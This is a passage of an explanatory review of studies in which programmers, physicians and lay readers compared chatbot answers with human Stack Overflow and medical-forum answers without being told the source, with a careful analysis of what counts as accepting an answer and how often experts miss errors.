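# Do experts accept chatbot answers to technical questions when the source is hidden, and why?

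## What it means to accept an answer, and how studies measure it

A software developer wants to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the remaining items in order, and finds two answers. One was written by another programmer and the other by a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, but the developer isn't told this. Since 2023, researchers have set up this situation with programmers, physicians, scientists and other domain experts, meaning people with training or work experience in the field of the question. They want to know how often experts choose the model's answer over a peer answer (one written by a human practitioner), why, and whether the experts notice when the model is wrong.

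Researchers have counted several different acts as accepting an answer, from a rater ticking a box in an experiment to a developer pasting the answer into a program that thousands of people use. Two acceptance figures can therefore differ simply because they measure different acts.

### Where the peer answers come from

In software, the peer answer usually comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. A user posts a question, other users post answers, and readers vote the answers up or down. Users earn reputation points mainly when others upvote their posts. They need 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025), though newcomers now get some "free votes" before they reach the threshold.

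Downvotes on Stack Overflow are scarce by design. Under the early rules, a downvote took away a fifth as much reputation as an upvote gave, and the voter lost a little too. Stack Overflow's *The Value of Downvoting or How Hacker News Gets It Wrong* (2009) reports 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes up to March of that year. A decent score is therefore only weak evidence that nobody found a fault.

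The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. According to the community guide on Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where users discuss how Stack Overflow and its sister sites work, the mark shows which answer solved the asker's problem or dealt with it most thoroughly. The accepted answer also moves to the top of the page on most of the sister sites, but not on Stack Overflow.

The accepted answer is one person's choice, and other users may prefer a different one. *From Query to Usable Code* (2016) distinguishes the "accepted" answer from the "best" (most upvoted) one. Stack Overflow awards its Populist badge for an answer that scores more than double an accepted answer whose own score is above 10. Stack Overflow (2026) congratulated 21 people who earned the badge in February 2026, and noted that such answers sometimes replace an outdated solution.

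Researchers like accepted answers because each comes with a human judgment, but that judgment is less reliable than it looks. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), an analysis of voting across the Stack Exchange sites, found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance. Voters also favoured an answer more strongly once the asker had accepted it, although its quality had not changed, and askers may rely on shortcuts such as an answer's rank on the page. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats the asker's mark and the community's votes as separate signals, and warns that earlier answers collect more of both just by being early. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier work in which accepted marks, scores and reputation misled users into adopting insecure code.

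A peer answer of this kind satisfied one person, so raters' preference between it and a chatbot's answer doesn't show whether the chatbot is right. Researchers have to check the correctness of both answers separately.

Anyone comparing a 2026 model with human answers must also rely mostly on old answers, which may well have been in the model's training data. Stack Overflow's public database lists 207,169 new questions for March 2014 and only 969 for September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German trade site. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the real fall is probably steeper. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) dealt with the age problem in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, a Purdue University study, by sampling questions from both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. However, people may have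 pasted in chatbot answers to the later questions, despite Stack Overflow's ban.

For years the site rejected questions without a single right answer, and it did not let all users ask them until February 2026. Comparisons that draw on its archive therefore mostly test narrow, checkable questions. We learn less from them about advice on matters such as which of two designs to choose.

### Five things that go by the name of acceptance

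Go back to the developer with the Python list. Suppose the programmer's answer is one line, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, with a remark that it works from Python 3.7 onwards. The model's answer runs to four tidy paragraphs, explains what a set is, and recommends `list(set(items))`. That is wrong for this question, because a Python set does not promise to keep the order. (The case is invented, and the mistake is more elementary than current models usually make, but it is easy to follow.)

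When asked which answer she would choose, the developer picks the longer one because it explains itself. Her choice is a preference, which is easy to collect but shows only how the answers compare with each other. A person can prefer the less bad of two wrong answers, or choose between two right ones based only on politeness.

When the researcher then asks whether the longer answer is correct, she says yes. This is a judgement of correctness, and a researcher who knows the answer is wrong will record a missed error. Preference and judged correctness can differ in either direction. For example, she might have preferred the longer answer for its explanation and still marked it as faulty.

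The researcher then asks how far she trusts it, on a scale from 1 to 7, and she gives it a 3 because she has had bad experiences with online answers. Trust in this sense is an attitude. Many researchers define it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", a definition from a 1995 model by the management scholar Roger Mayer and colleagues. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, complain that software engineering papers often equate trust with the rate at which developers accept generated code. They have a point, because the acceptance rate also depends on time pressure, the nature of the task and the consequences of a mistake.

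Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer but pastes it in because her deadline is an hour away is still relying on it, since reliance is conduct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure trust and reliance, draw the same distinction: trust is a subjective perception and reliance is observable behaviour. They add that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which deals with students choosing between human experts and AI systems, offers an explanation for the opposite combination, high trust with little reliance. Students judge an expert's knowledge when they decide how far to trust, but how easy the expert is to approach matters more when they decide whom to ask.

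Before pasting the line, the developer ran it once on the list 1, 2, 2, 3. It returned 1, 2, 3, which looks right, but the test didn't reveal the fault because Python happens to return these small whole numbers in ascending order. A list of names could have come back in a different order. The minute she spent on the test is her verification effort, the time and work that go into checking an answer.

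Whether checking an answer shows distrust depends on the theory of trust. Some of the philosophers whom Baltes and colleagues survey hold that trust and monitoring exclude each other, so a person who tests everything does not trust at all, whatever trust rating she gives. Under Mayer's definition, willingness to be vulnerable counts as trust whether or not the person could check. A record of checking alone is not enough to show whether someone distrusts the answer, since habit or company rules could produce the same behaviour.

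Judging by her trust rating, this developer is a sceptic. Judging by what she pasted, she is a convert. Both records are accurate.

### What each kind of study can show

In a blind comparison, raters judge answers without learning who or what wrote them. If the blinding works, their preferences are based on the text. To check this, a careful researcher also collects a source guess, the rater's judgement of which answer the machine wrote. If raters often guess correctly, they may be judging the machine and not the answer. Kabir and colleagues ask separately whether programmers can tell human and machine answers apart, whether they can spot misinformation, and which answers they prefer, though their stated interest in the first question was the cues that programmers use. Blinding makes the comparison somewhat less realistic, because raters see bare text without the votes, dates and comments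 that a Stack Overflow reader would normally use.

In a source label experiment, by contrast, the researcher shows the answer with a statement that a person or an AI wrote it. The statement varies and may be false, but the text stays the same, so any difference in the ratings comes from what people believe about the source.

Researchers can measure how well experts catch mistakes by showing them answers with planted errors, or answers already known to be wrong, and counting how many experts accept them. This is the most direct way to measure missed errors, but it is little help in estimating how often people encounter errors in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how many to include.

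Field data are records of what people do in real work, such as votes, accepted-answer marks, edits, deletions, and code that reaches a finished program. These people's choices have real consequences, and they aren't acting for an experimenter. But the answers weren't assigned at random, and the analyst often has to infer which ones a machine wrote.

Surveys reach thousands of working developers and are the natural way to measure stated trust. But they measure reliance and checking only through what developers remember, or like to believe, about their own habits. Observing developers at work reduces some of this bias, but studies that do so include far fewer people.

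Few experiments in the wider literature on AI advice study experts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, typically lay people or paid online workers, and many of the tasks were unrelated to what the participants knew. These results transfer poorly to a programmer reading about the programming language she uses, who may know enough to catch a mistake but may also be confident enough to skip the check.

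### The two rates that matter most

The share of a chatbot's answers that experts accept is not enough to show how well they judged those answers. An acceptance rate of 85 per cent would mean that the experts were slightly too strict if all the answers were correct, but that they accepted many errors if half were wrong. Measuring their judgement takes two rates: the share of correct answers they accept, and the share of wrong answers they accept, which is the missed-error rate. In research on AI advice, accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

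An invented example shows why both acceptance rates matter. An easy-going reader accepts 11 of every 12 correct answers and 3 of every 4 wrong ones. A careful reader accepts correct answers at the same rate but only 1 of every 4 wrong ones. Each reads 100 answers from a strong model, which gets 96 right, and 100 from a weak model, which gets 60 right.

| Reader | Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
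|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going | Strong | 88 of 96 | 3 of 4 | 91 |
| Careful | Strong | 88 of 96 | 1 of 4 | 89 |
| Easy-going | Weak | 55 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 85 |
| Careful | Weak | 55 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 65 |

With the strong model, the easy-going reader accepts 91 per cent of answers, which does little harm because only three of those accepted are bad. With the weak model, the same habits produce an only slightly lower acceptance rate, 85 per cent, but let through 30 bad answers, more than a third of those accepted. The two readers' acceptance rates are also nearly the same when the model is strong (91 and 89 per cent), although the easy-going reader is three times as likely to miss an error.

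The same arithmetic gives the number of right decisions. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* for an experiment on used-car prices in which the AI's advice was correct in 75 per cent of cases. If *x* is the share of correct advice people follow and *y* the share of wrong advice they override, they decide correctly in 0.75*x* + 0.25*y* of cases. The missed-error rate is 1 − *y*. For the weak model above, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the easy-going reader makes 65 right decisions in 100 (0.6 × 11/12 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.65) and the careful reader makes 85.

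The formula gives every mistake the same weight, but some mistakes in software do more harm than others. A developer who rejects a good answer spends a few more minutes searching. Accepting a bad answer may do no harm, if the program crashes at once and the developer fixes it, or a great deal, if the answer opens a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

Better models make the missed-error rate harder to measure. A hundred answers from the strong model contain four errors, far too few to distinguish a reader who misses a quarter of them from one who misses three quarters. A researcher studying a strong model must collect a very large number of answers or add errors by hand.

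A programmer who accepts a correct answer may have learned from it, or may have already known the solution and recognised it. Even the pair of rates cannot separate these cases, and Raees and Papangelis stress that plain agreement with an AI cannot either. Studies usually address this by asking for the person's own judgement, showing the advice, then asking again; 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 experiments did so. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) divides the informative cases into four. When the first judgement was wrong and the advice is right, the person either switches, which is correct reliance on the AI, or wrongly keeps her own view. When the first judgement was right and the advice is wrong, she either keeps her view or switches, and in this stricter scheme only that switch counts as over-reliance. A blind comparison that shows raters the finished answers straight away records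 no first judgement, so its acceptance figures combine raters persuaded by an answer with raters who recognised a solution they already knew.

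## Blind comparisons of chatbot and Stack Overflow answers

In 2023, three groups of researchers ran nearly the same experiment. They gave ChatGPT questions from Stack Overflow and asked people who program to compare its answers with human ones, without saying which was which. All three groups used GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, but got quite different results.

Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, found that Java developers chose ChatGPT's answer in 68 per cent of comparisons. In the Purdue study, which Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) first released as *Who Answers It Better?*, participants chose it in 35 per cent. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, found it ahead in only 11 per cent of responses. (Two different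 researchers named Kabir led the first two studies, so it is easier to call the first one the Virginia Tech study, after its lead author's university.)

| | Virginia Tech | Purdue | Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 30 Java developers | 11 students, 1 engineer | 7 people |
| Questions | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Comparisons | 300 | 56 | about 66 |
| Faults in ChatGPT's answers | none "fundamentally wrong" (authors) | 5 of 8 wrong (authors) | factual errors in 27% (raters) |
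| Human answer preferred | 32% | 65% | 54% |
| ChatGPT answer preferred | 68% | 35% | 11% |
| No preference | not an option | not an option | 35% |
| Correct source guesses | not asked | 81% | 86% |

### Who compared what

The Virginia Tech team started from 130 Stack Overflow threads that programmers had cited in the code of 357 GitHub projects. The team picked 32 of the questions, avoiding long ones that might put participants off, and gave each of 30 developers ten pairs of answers in an online form that took 30 to 40 minutes. Two thirds of the developers had only one or two years of Java experience, and two had more than five. The developers marked each answer in a pair as correct, incorrect or unsure, compared the two for readability and informativeness, and chose the one they preferred.

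The Purdue study used a harder set of eight questions, on C++, PHP, HTML/CSS, JavaScript and Python, and ChatGPT had answered five of them wrongly. The participants, recruited by word of mouth, were seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. For each pair of answers, they rated both, said which they preferred, guessed which one a machine had written, and then picked out the incorrect answer if they thought there was one. They could search the web and read documentation, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Everyone used the full 20 minutes and got through about five pairs. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.21. The gap was smaller for usefulness (4.21 against 3.42), and there was almost no gap for comprehensiveness.

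Xu and colleagues used 20 Java and 20 Python questions from 2022, each with an accepted answer and more than five upvotes. They assigned every question to two participants with at least two years of programming experience, and told them to skip any question they knew too little about or had already read. Fourteen forms, 17 per cent of the total, came back unanswered, which implies that 66 of 80 were usable. Participants thought the human answer fully addressed the question in 84 per cent of cases and ChatGPT's in 52 per cent. The 54 and 11 per cent come from comparing the two answers' overall scores, as participants did not have to pick the better one. The other 35 per cent are presumably ties.

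### Did the better answer win?

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that ChatGPT's answers were good in one study and bad in the other two, and that people preferred good answers. There is something to this. The Virginia Tech authors read ChatGPT's answers to all 130 questions and judged none of them, and none of the human ones, fundamentally wrong. The Purdue researchers checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions, from which they later drew their eight, and found 52 per cent incorrect. (Their preprint gives the count as 259, but with 248 correct answers it should be 269.)

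The 517 questions were a deliberate mix of popular and obscure, old and new. ChatGPT got 45 per cent of the most viewed questions wrong and 58 per cent of the least viewed. It got 47 per cent wrong of those posted before its release and 58 per cent of later ones. Whether the asker wanted a concept explained, a task done or a bug found made no significant difference. More than half of the wrong answers had what the researchers call a conceptual error, where ChatGPT misunderstood the question. Faulty code usually had the wrong logic or called functions wrongly, and sometimes the functions didn't exist. Only 2 per cent of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer rejects at once.

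ChatGPT probably did better on the Virginia Tech questions partly because they came from threads that programmers had cited in their own code, which usually cover common problems with workable solutions. The two teams also judged the answers by different standards. At Purdue, two researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted answer and the documentation, and they counted some as incorrect that had only a few bad lines. The Virginia Tech team used a much more lenient test, which was whether an answer was "fundamentally wrong."

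An example in the Virginia Tech paper shows how far apart the two standards are. The question was how to use Java to read and write the Windows registry, where the operating system stores settings. The most upvoted human answer contains 386 lines of code with hardly any explanation. ChatGPT's answer gives two short snippets that use a library called JNA, and all the Virginia Tech researchers preferred it. However, the first snippet takes the constant `HKEY_CURRENT_USER` from the class `Advapi32Util`, where JNA doesn't define it, so the code as printed would not compile. A developer could fix this in a minute by taking the constant from `WinReg`, as the second snippet does. The paper doesn't mention the mistake, but the Purdue researchers would probably have marked the answer as incorrect because of it.

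Another estimate suggests that the judge's strictness matters a good deal. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI*, put the accuracy of `text-davinci-003`, a slightly older OpenAI model, at 71 to 75 per cent on Python and JavaScript questions from 2022. The first author alone judged a sample of 200 answers. It seems unlikely that the older model was so much more accurate than the one that got 48 per cent right at Purdue. The questions differed, since Hasan and colleagues took only those whose accepted answer contained code, but part of the gap is probably because their one judge was more lenient than the two at Purdue.

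Answer quality did differ between the Virginia Tech study and the other two, though by less than 52 per cent against zero, and preference differed in the same direction. Preference did not follow quality between the Purdue and Xu studies. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the Purdue study were wrong, while Xu's participants reported factual errors in only 27 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, but ChatGPT did worse with Xu's participants.

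Some of the difference between the studies comes from how the researchers counted. If we split Xu's ties evenly, ChatGPT's share rises to about 29 per cent, which is not far from 35. If we leave the ties out, it falls to 17. The 27 per cent also includes only the errors that participants noticed. If they missed errors as often as the Purdue participants did (39 per cent of the time), the true share would be nearer 44 per cent. With these two adjustments, one of which is a guess, the studies look fairly consistent.

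This interpretation explains the differences between the studies better than the results within them. The Virginia Tech researchers compared their own choices with the developers' majority choices and disagreed on five of the 32 questions. On one of the five, about making code more efficient, the researchers were very confident that the human answer gave the faster solution, but most developers preferred ChatGPT's. Across all 300 ratings, even the developers' own judgments of correctness were only weakly related to their preferences.

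### Old threads and their accepted answers

GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on the Virginia Tech threads, since its training data runs to September 2021 and every thread in the study is older than that. The researchers admit that they may have overestimated ChatGPT for this reason, but they think the effect is small because the training data was so large. That argument isn't very reassuring, because these threads were popular and programmers had copied their contents into hundreds of projects, so the training data could have included the same solution many times. If so, the developers may have been comparing a Stack Overflow answer with a tidier version of itself, or of several answers from the same page.

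Xu and colleagues chose questions from 2022 to avoid this, which put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. One participant preferred a human answer because it solved the problem "with the latest knowledge". About half of the 517 questions in the Purdue study date from after November 2022. The age of the questions may explain more of the disagreement than any other feature of them, but none of the three teams varied it while keeping the rest of the preference test the same.

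The human answers also differed between the two studies. Xu's participants found factual errors in only 2 per cent of them, so ChatGPT was being compared with strong answers. The Virginia Tech developers had more trouble with the human answers, marking them "unsure" 69 times and ChatGPT's 40 times. They called ChatGPT's answers correct slightly more often (231 times against 206) and incorrect slightly more often (29 against 25). Being hard to check seems to have hurt the human answers more than being wrong did.

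People who see only the text of Stack Overflow answers also often disagree with the site about which is best. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) includes a test in which people saw only a question and two human answers. On 184 questions, they agreed with Stack Overflow's choice of the best answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A chatbot may therefore beat the accepted answer in a blind comparison without beating the best human answer on the page. The Virginia Tech team reduced this problem a little by using either the accepted or the most upvoted answer.

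There is little evidence that experience affects which answers developers prefer. Most of the Virginia Tech developers were near the start of their careers, but Purdue's participants were nearly all students, yet they preferred the human answers. At Virginia Tech, the most experienced group of five (two had more than five years, two had three to five) called ChatGPT's answers incorrect 11 times out of 50, more than any other group. They still preferred ChatGPT's answers 66 per cent of the time, which was about average. Each group had a partly different set of questions, so this is only weak evidence that experience makes people more critical of an answer without changing which one they prefer.

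### Wrong answers that people preferred or missed

In the Purdue study, 77 per cent of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong. The researchers use this figure to argue that appearances mislead people. However, ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so 62.5 per cent of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong even if participants had chosen at random and seen all eight questions equally often.

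The gap between 77 and 62.5 per cent could be due to chance. The exact figure, 77.27 per cent, corresponds to 17 out of 22 picks. If each pick had a 62.5 per cent chance of being wrong, 17 or more would be wrong about 11 per cent of the time. The 62.5 per cent baseline may also be too low, because the participants didn't see all eight questions equally often. They took them in the same order, skipped unfamiliar ones and ran out of time after about five. If the early questions were mostly ones that ChatGPT had got wrong, the baseline could have been 77 per cent or higher.

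The number does show that correctness gave the human answers less of an advantage than it should have. Suppose again that the 56 comparisons followed the five-to-three mix. Then the participants preferred ChatGPT in about 43 per cent of the pairs where it was wrong and 21 per cent of those where it was right:

0.348 × 0.773 / 0.625 ≈ 0.43 and 0.348 × 0.227 / 0.375 ≈ 0.21

There were too few questions to conclude that people liked the wrong answers better, since one correct but clumsy answer could produce the whole difference. But the pattern is the opposite of what people choosing mainly by correctness would have produced, even though ten of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

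The Purdue participants failed to identify the wrong answer 39 per cent of the time. (The preprint's abstract gives 39.34 per cent as the share of ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, but in the results that is the missed-error figure, and the preference is 34.82 per cent.) Conditions were fairly favourable, since participants had an accepted human answer next to the wrong one, had access to documentation, and were asked on every page which answer was incorrect. A developer at work usually has one answer and nobody asking whether it is wrong, but she can run the code and has a reason to care whether it works.

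Neither of the other studies has a comparable figure. Xu and colleagues recorded the errors that participants reported, but did not check the answers independently to see how many they had missed. The Virginia Tech study included no answers that its researchers considered fundamentally wrong, so it could only measure how often developers accepted sound ones. Developers accepted 77 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 69 per cent of the human ones, and marked most of the rest "unsure". Assessing experts' judgement requires both this acceptance rate and the rate at which they miss errors, which the Purdue study measured with different people and different questions.

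### How blind were the raters?

Participants could usually tell which answer was the machine's. At Purdue, they guessed correctly 81 per cent of the time and wrongly 14 per cent of the time. Some of the correct guesses must have been luck. If people who can't tell are right as often as they are wrong, subtracting the wrong guesses from the right ones gives an estimate of how often participants really knew, which is about two thirds of the time. Xu's participants picked out the machine's answer for 86 per cent of questions, and the same reasoning gives an estimate between 72 and 86 per cent. The range is wide because they could also answer that they didn't know, and the paper doesn't separate those replies from wrong guesses.

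The Virginia Tech team asked developers five questions about each pair of answers, none of them about the source. The developers were probably not much worse at recognizing it than participants who were asked to guess. The team told them they could look things up but not on Stack Overflow or ChatGPT, which largely revealed where the two answers came from. In the registry example, the human answer begins by remarking that the question is old and then describes an "amazing piece of code" that its author had recently found, a style GPT-3.5 did not use unless asked.

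Readers seem to recognize chatbot answers by their prose. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) includes an April 2023 survey in which 44 respondents saw Python or Java code with no accompanying prose and judged whether ChatGPT or a person had written it. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and they attributed most of ChatGPT's code to people. Researchers could therefore hide the source much better by showing only the code or by having someone rewrite both answers in one style. But they would lose some of what they wanted to measure, because the explanation is part of what readers accept or reject.

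Because the blinding failed, the Purdue and Xu results may partly reflect prejudice against machine-written answers. If so, ChatGPT would have scored higher in a properly blind test. Participants in both studies rated the answers before anyone asked them to guess the source, but this reduces the concern only slightly, since they could have recognized ChatGPT's answer while reading. One way to check for prejudice is to look separately at the pairs where participants guessed wrongly, but the Purdue study had only about eight.

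One reason to think that prejudice didn't drive the results is that participants could judge an answer before guessing its source. Five of the 12 Purdue participants said that they recognised the machine by its strange or impossible errors, so they had found something wrong with an answer before they decided that a machine had written it.

The Purdue participants also seem to have looked for errors by judging the text, not by guessing which answer came from ChatGPT. Every wrong ChatGPT answer appeared beside an accepted human one, and participants caught 61 per cent of the wrong ones. Someone who marked as wrong whichever answer she thought was ChatGPT's would have caught about 81 per cent, but would also have rejected most of the correct ChatGPT answers.

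The Virginia Tech developers preferred ChatGPT's answers. If they recognised them about as often as the others did, then recognising ChatGPT wasn't enough by itself to turn people against it, at least in 2023 and when the answers were sound.

### Few people and few questions

The Purdue researchers tested their results as though the 56 comparisons were 56 separate pieces of evidence. They came from 12 people and eight questions. A participant who can't stand long answers will show it on every page, and a question with a brilliant human answer will go the same way with nearly everyone. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of truly independent ratings that would carry the same information:

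effective size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of ratings, *m* is how many each person gave, and *ρ* is how strongly one person's ratings resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

None of the three papers reports a value for *ρ*. If we assume a modest 0.2, Purdue's 56 comparisons are equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and the 95 per cent range around ChatGPT's 35 per cent widens from 22–47 to 18–51. The wider range just includes 50 per cent, so the preference for human answers is likely but not certain, even for these eight questions. This correction accounts only for repeated people, and accounting for repeated questions too would widen the range further.

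The Purdue percentages also don't match whole numbers of comparisons. The reported 34.82 per cent of 56 is 19.5, while the 77.27 per cent points to 22 preferred ChatGPT answers, which would be 39 per cent of 56. Perhaps the researchers averaged over participants or left out incomplete pages. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall picture, but quoting these figures to two decimal places is pointless.

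The Virginia Tech result is more reliable. The same correction widens its range from 62–73 to 59–77 per cent, still well above half. Three questions went to all 30 developers and supplied 90 of the 300 ratings, so counting by question is a useful check. The majority preferred ChatGPT's answer on 25 questions and the human answer on five, with two ties. If each question were a coin toss, a split this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000. All six groups of developers also preferred ChatGPT, at rates from 54 to 76 per cent. We can be fairly confident that developers like these preferred GPT-3.5's answers to short, established Java questions.

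Seven people filled in Xu's 66 forms, about nine each. Five times as many responses favoured the human answer as favoured ChatGPT's, so the direction is clear enough, but the exact size of the gap depends heavily on who those seven people were. No correction can make up for the choice of questions either. Each team drew a different kind of question from Stack Overflow, and their results differ by far more than the statistical ranges would suggest.

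### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026, though a small study could easily have escaped notice. Even a recent paper may test older models. In *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, for example, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) used GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's LLaMA 2. They mainly measured how closely the models' answers resembled the accepted ones in wording and meaning, which is weak evidence of what an expert would choose.

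The Purdue researchers also gave GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. It answered six correctly. If GPT-4 corrected the same share of all GPT-3.5's wrong answers and made no new mistakes, the error rate across the 517 questions would fall from 52 to about 37 per cent. Those assumptions are generous to GPT-4, but models have improved so much since then that neither figure is a reliable estimate of a current model's error rate.

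*When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study. It covers hardware description languages such as Verilog and VHDL, which engineers use to design digital circuits. For each of 363 questions, engineers compared the accepted Stack Overflow answer with an answer from one model, which the researchers picked at random from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. The nineteen engineers had one to three years of experience, and in most cases only one of them judged the pair. A second person repeated part of the work and agreed in over 90 per cent of cases.

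The comparison by Hu and colleagues wasn't blind, because they shuffled the order of the two answers but labelled each one as the accepted answer or the model's. The engineers found the model's answer more readable for 58 per cent of the questions and the human answer more readable for 35 per cent. In the earlier Virginia Tech study, which used a far weaker model and no labels, 54 per cent of ratings favoured ChatGPT for readability and 27 per cent favoured the human answer. The two studies differ too much in subjects and labelling to tell whether anything changed between them, but the model had the advantage in readability in both.

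Hu and colleagues asked whether the model's answer covered the core of the accepted one, not whether it was correct or which answer the engineers would use. It covered the core fully in 51 per cent of cases and partly in 41 per cent. They rightly warn against reading the remainder as errors, because a circuit problem can have several good solutions. The engineers also called 69 per cent of the model's answers wordy, compared with 6 per cent of the human ones. If software developers see the same difference, removing the labels would not make a new comparison blind, because they could still recognise the model's answers by their length and padding.

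## Blind comparisons by physicians, scientists and other professionals

Physicians, law professors, scientists and people in dozens of office jobs have also compared machine answers with those of their peers. Many of them saw answers from better models than GPT-3.5, which the software studies used. They preferred the machine answers between a third and three quarters of the time. Some of that range comes from differences between the models, but some probably comes from how much effort the human writers made, since a few left a short reply on a forum and others worked for most of a day.

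### Forum doctors against GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a telemedicine site where registered physicians answer the public. They kept the doctor's reply to each question and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, write another. Four physicians then voted yes, maybe or no on whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. From these votes, the researchers classed 56 per cent of the answers as high-accuracy and 44 per cent as low-accuracy. Three "maybe" votes and one "yes" made an answer low-accuracy, so that group includes answers that the physicians merely doubted.

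The main experiments used 300 lay people in three groups of 100. Each person read ten answers, one at a time, from a pool of 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. The first group tried to identify the source of each answer and was right 50 to 53 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Participants in the Purdue and Xu studies were right more than 80 per cent of the time. The medical answers probably gave readers fewer clues to their source, since GPT-3's averaged 40 to 44 words and the doctors' 47.

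The second group rated the answers without being told anything about the source.

| Lay ratings | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

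The high-accuracy answers scored statistically significantly higher than the doctors' on every measure except the one in the last row. The low-accuracy answers did so only on understanding, and were otherwise level with the doctors'. These readers accepted 95 per cent of the high-accuracy machine answers as valid and 87 per cent of the low-accuracy ones, so their acceptance is almost no guide to an answer's accuracy.

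Each member of the third group read at the start that all their answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so many were false. The labels had little effect on most ratings. The clearest exception was that people trusted the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The "doctor" label did not raise trust in the low-accuracy answers, and "doctor assisted by AI" did not raise trust the way "doctor" did.

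Shekar and colleagues also ran a smaller test with experts, which they call preliminary. Six physicians scored GPT-3's answers and the doctors' replies without knowing which were which, and showed no significant preference for either on accuracy, completeness or what the researchers call strength. Three other physicians, who knew the sources, scored GPT-3's answers lower on all three. The difference in accuracy scores was very unlikely to be due to chance.

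Knowing that a machine wrote an answer may well make physicians harsher, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because different people gave the blind and the informed ratings. Three strict graders who disliked GPT-3's vagueness could have produced much the same gap. A stronger study would have randomly assigned physicians to the two conditions and used more than nine.

If the effect is real, it also makes the lay results less certain, because the four physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy knew that a machine had written them. Some "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their label, and the public a little less gullible than the table suggests. The paper's abstract, on the other hand, overstates how well GPT-3 did with experts. It reports that both experts and lay people found GPT-3's answers more accurate and thorough than the doctors',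 but the blind physicians found no reliable difference.

### What a forum reply is worth

Physicians rated GPT-3 level with doctors, which is surprising because it was a weak model even by 2023 standards. The doctors' replies help explain the result. One person asked how to diagnose suspected occipital neuralgia, a nerve pain in the back of the head, four years after a brain injury. The doctor's reply mostly repeats the question and then recommends seeing a primary care doctor or a paediatric neurologist. GPT-3 does answer the question, listing a medical history, a physical examination, imaging and nerve tests.

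Other replies from forum doctors were much better. When asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, a doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it. GPT-3 answered in one sentence that the operation might or might not help. Forum doctors can clearly write good answers, but they have little reason to do so every time. Hedrih (2025) points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that they tend to contribute voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than to give the most thorough answer they can.

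The same caution applies to the best-known early comparison in medicine, which John Ayers and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023. As Shekar and colleagues summarise it, expert evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as higher in quality and more empathetic than physicians' answers. The physicians had written their answers on a public social media forum. Expressing empathy in particular takes extra sentences, which a chatbot can write much faster than a volunteer.

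This result matters for patients whose only alternative is a forum, but it is weak evidence about how a chatbot compares with a doctor who has the patient's notes and twenty minutes to spare. Stack Overflow answers are a mixed case because volunteers write them too, but more work has usually gone into an accepted answer than into a medical forum reply.

### Law professors answering from memory

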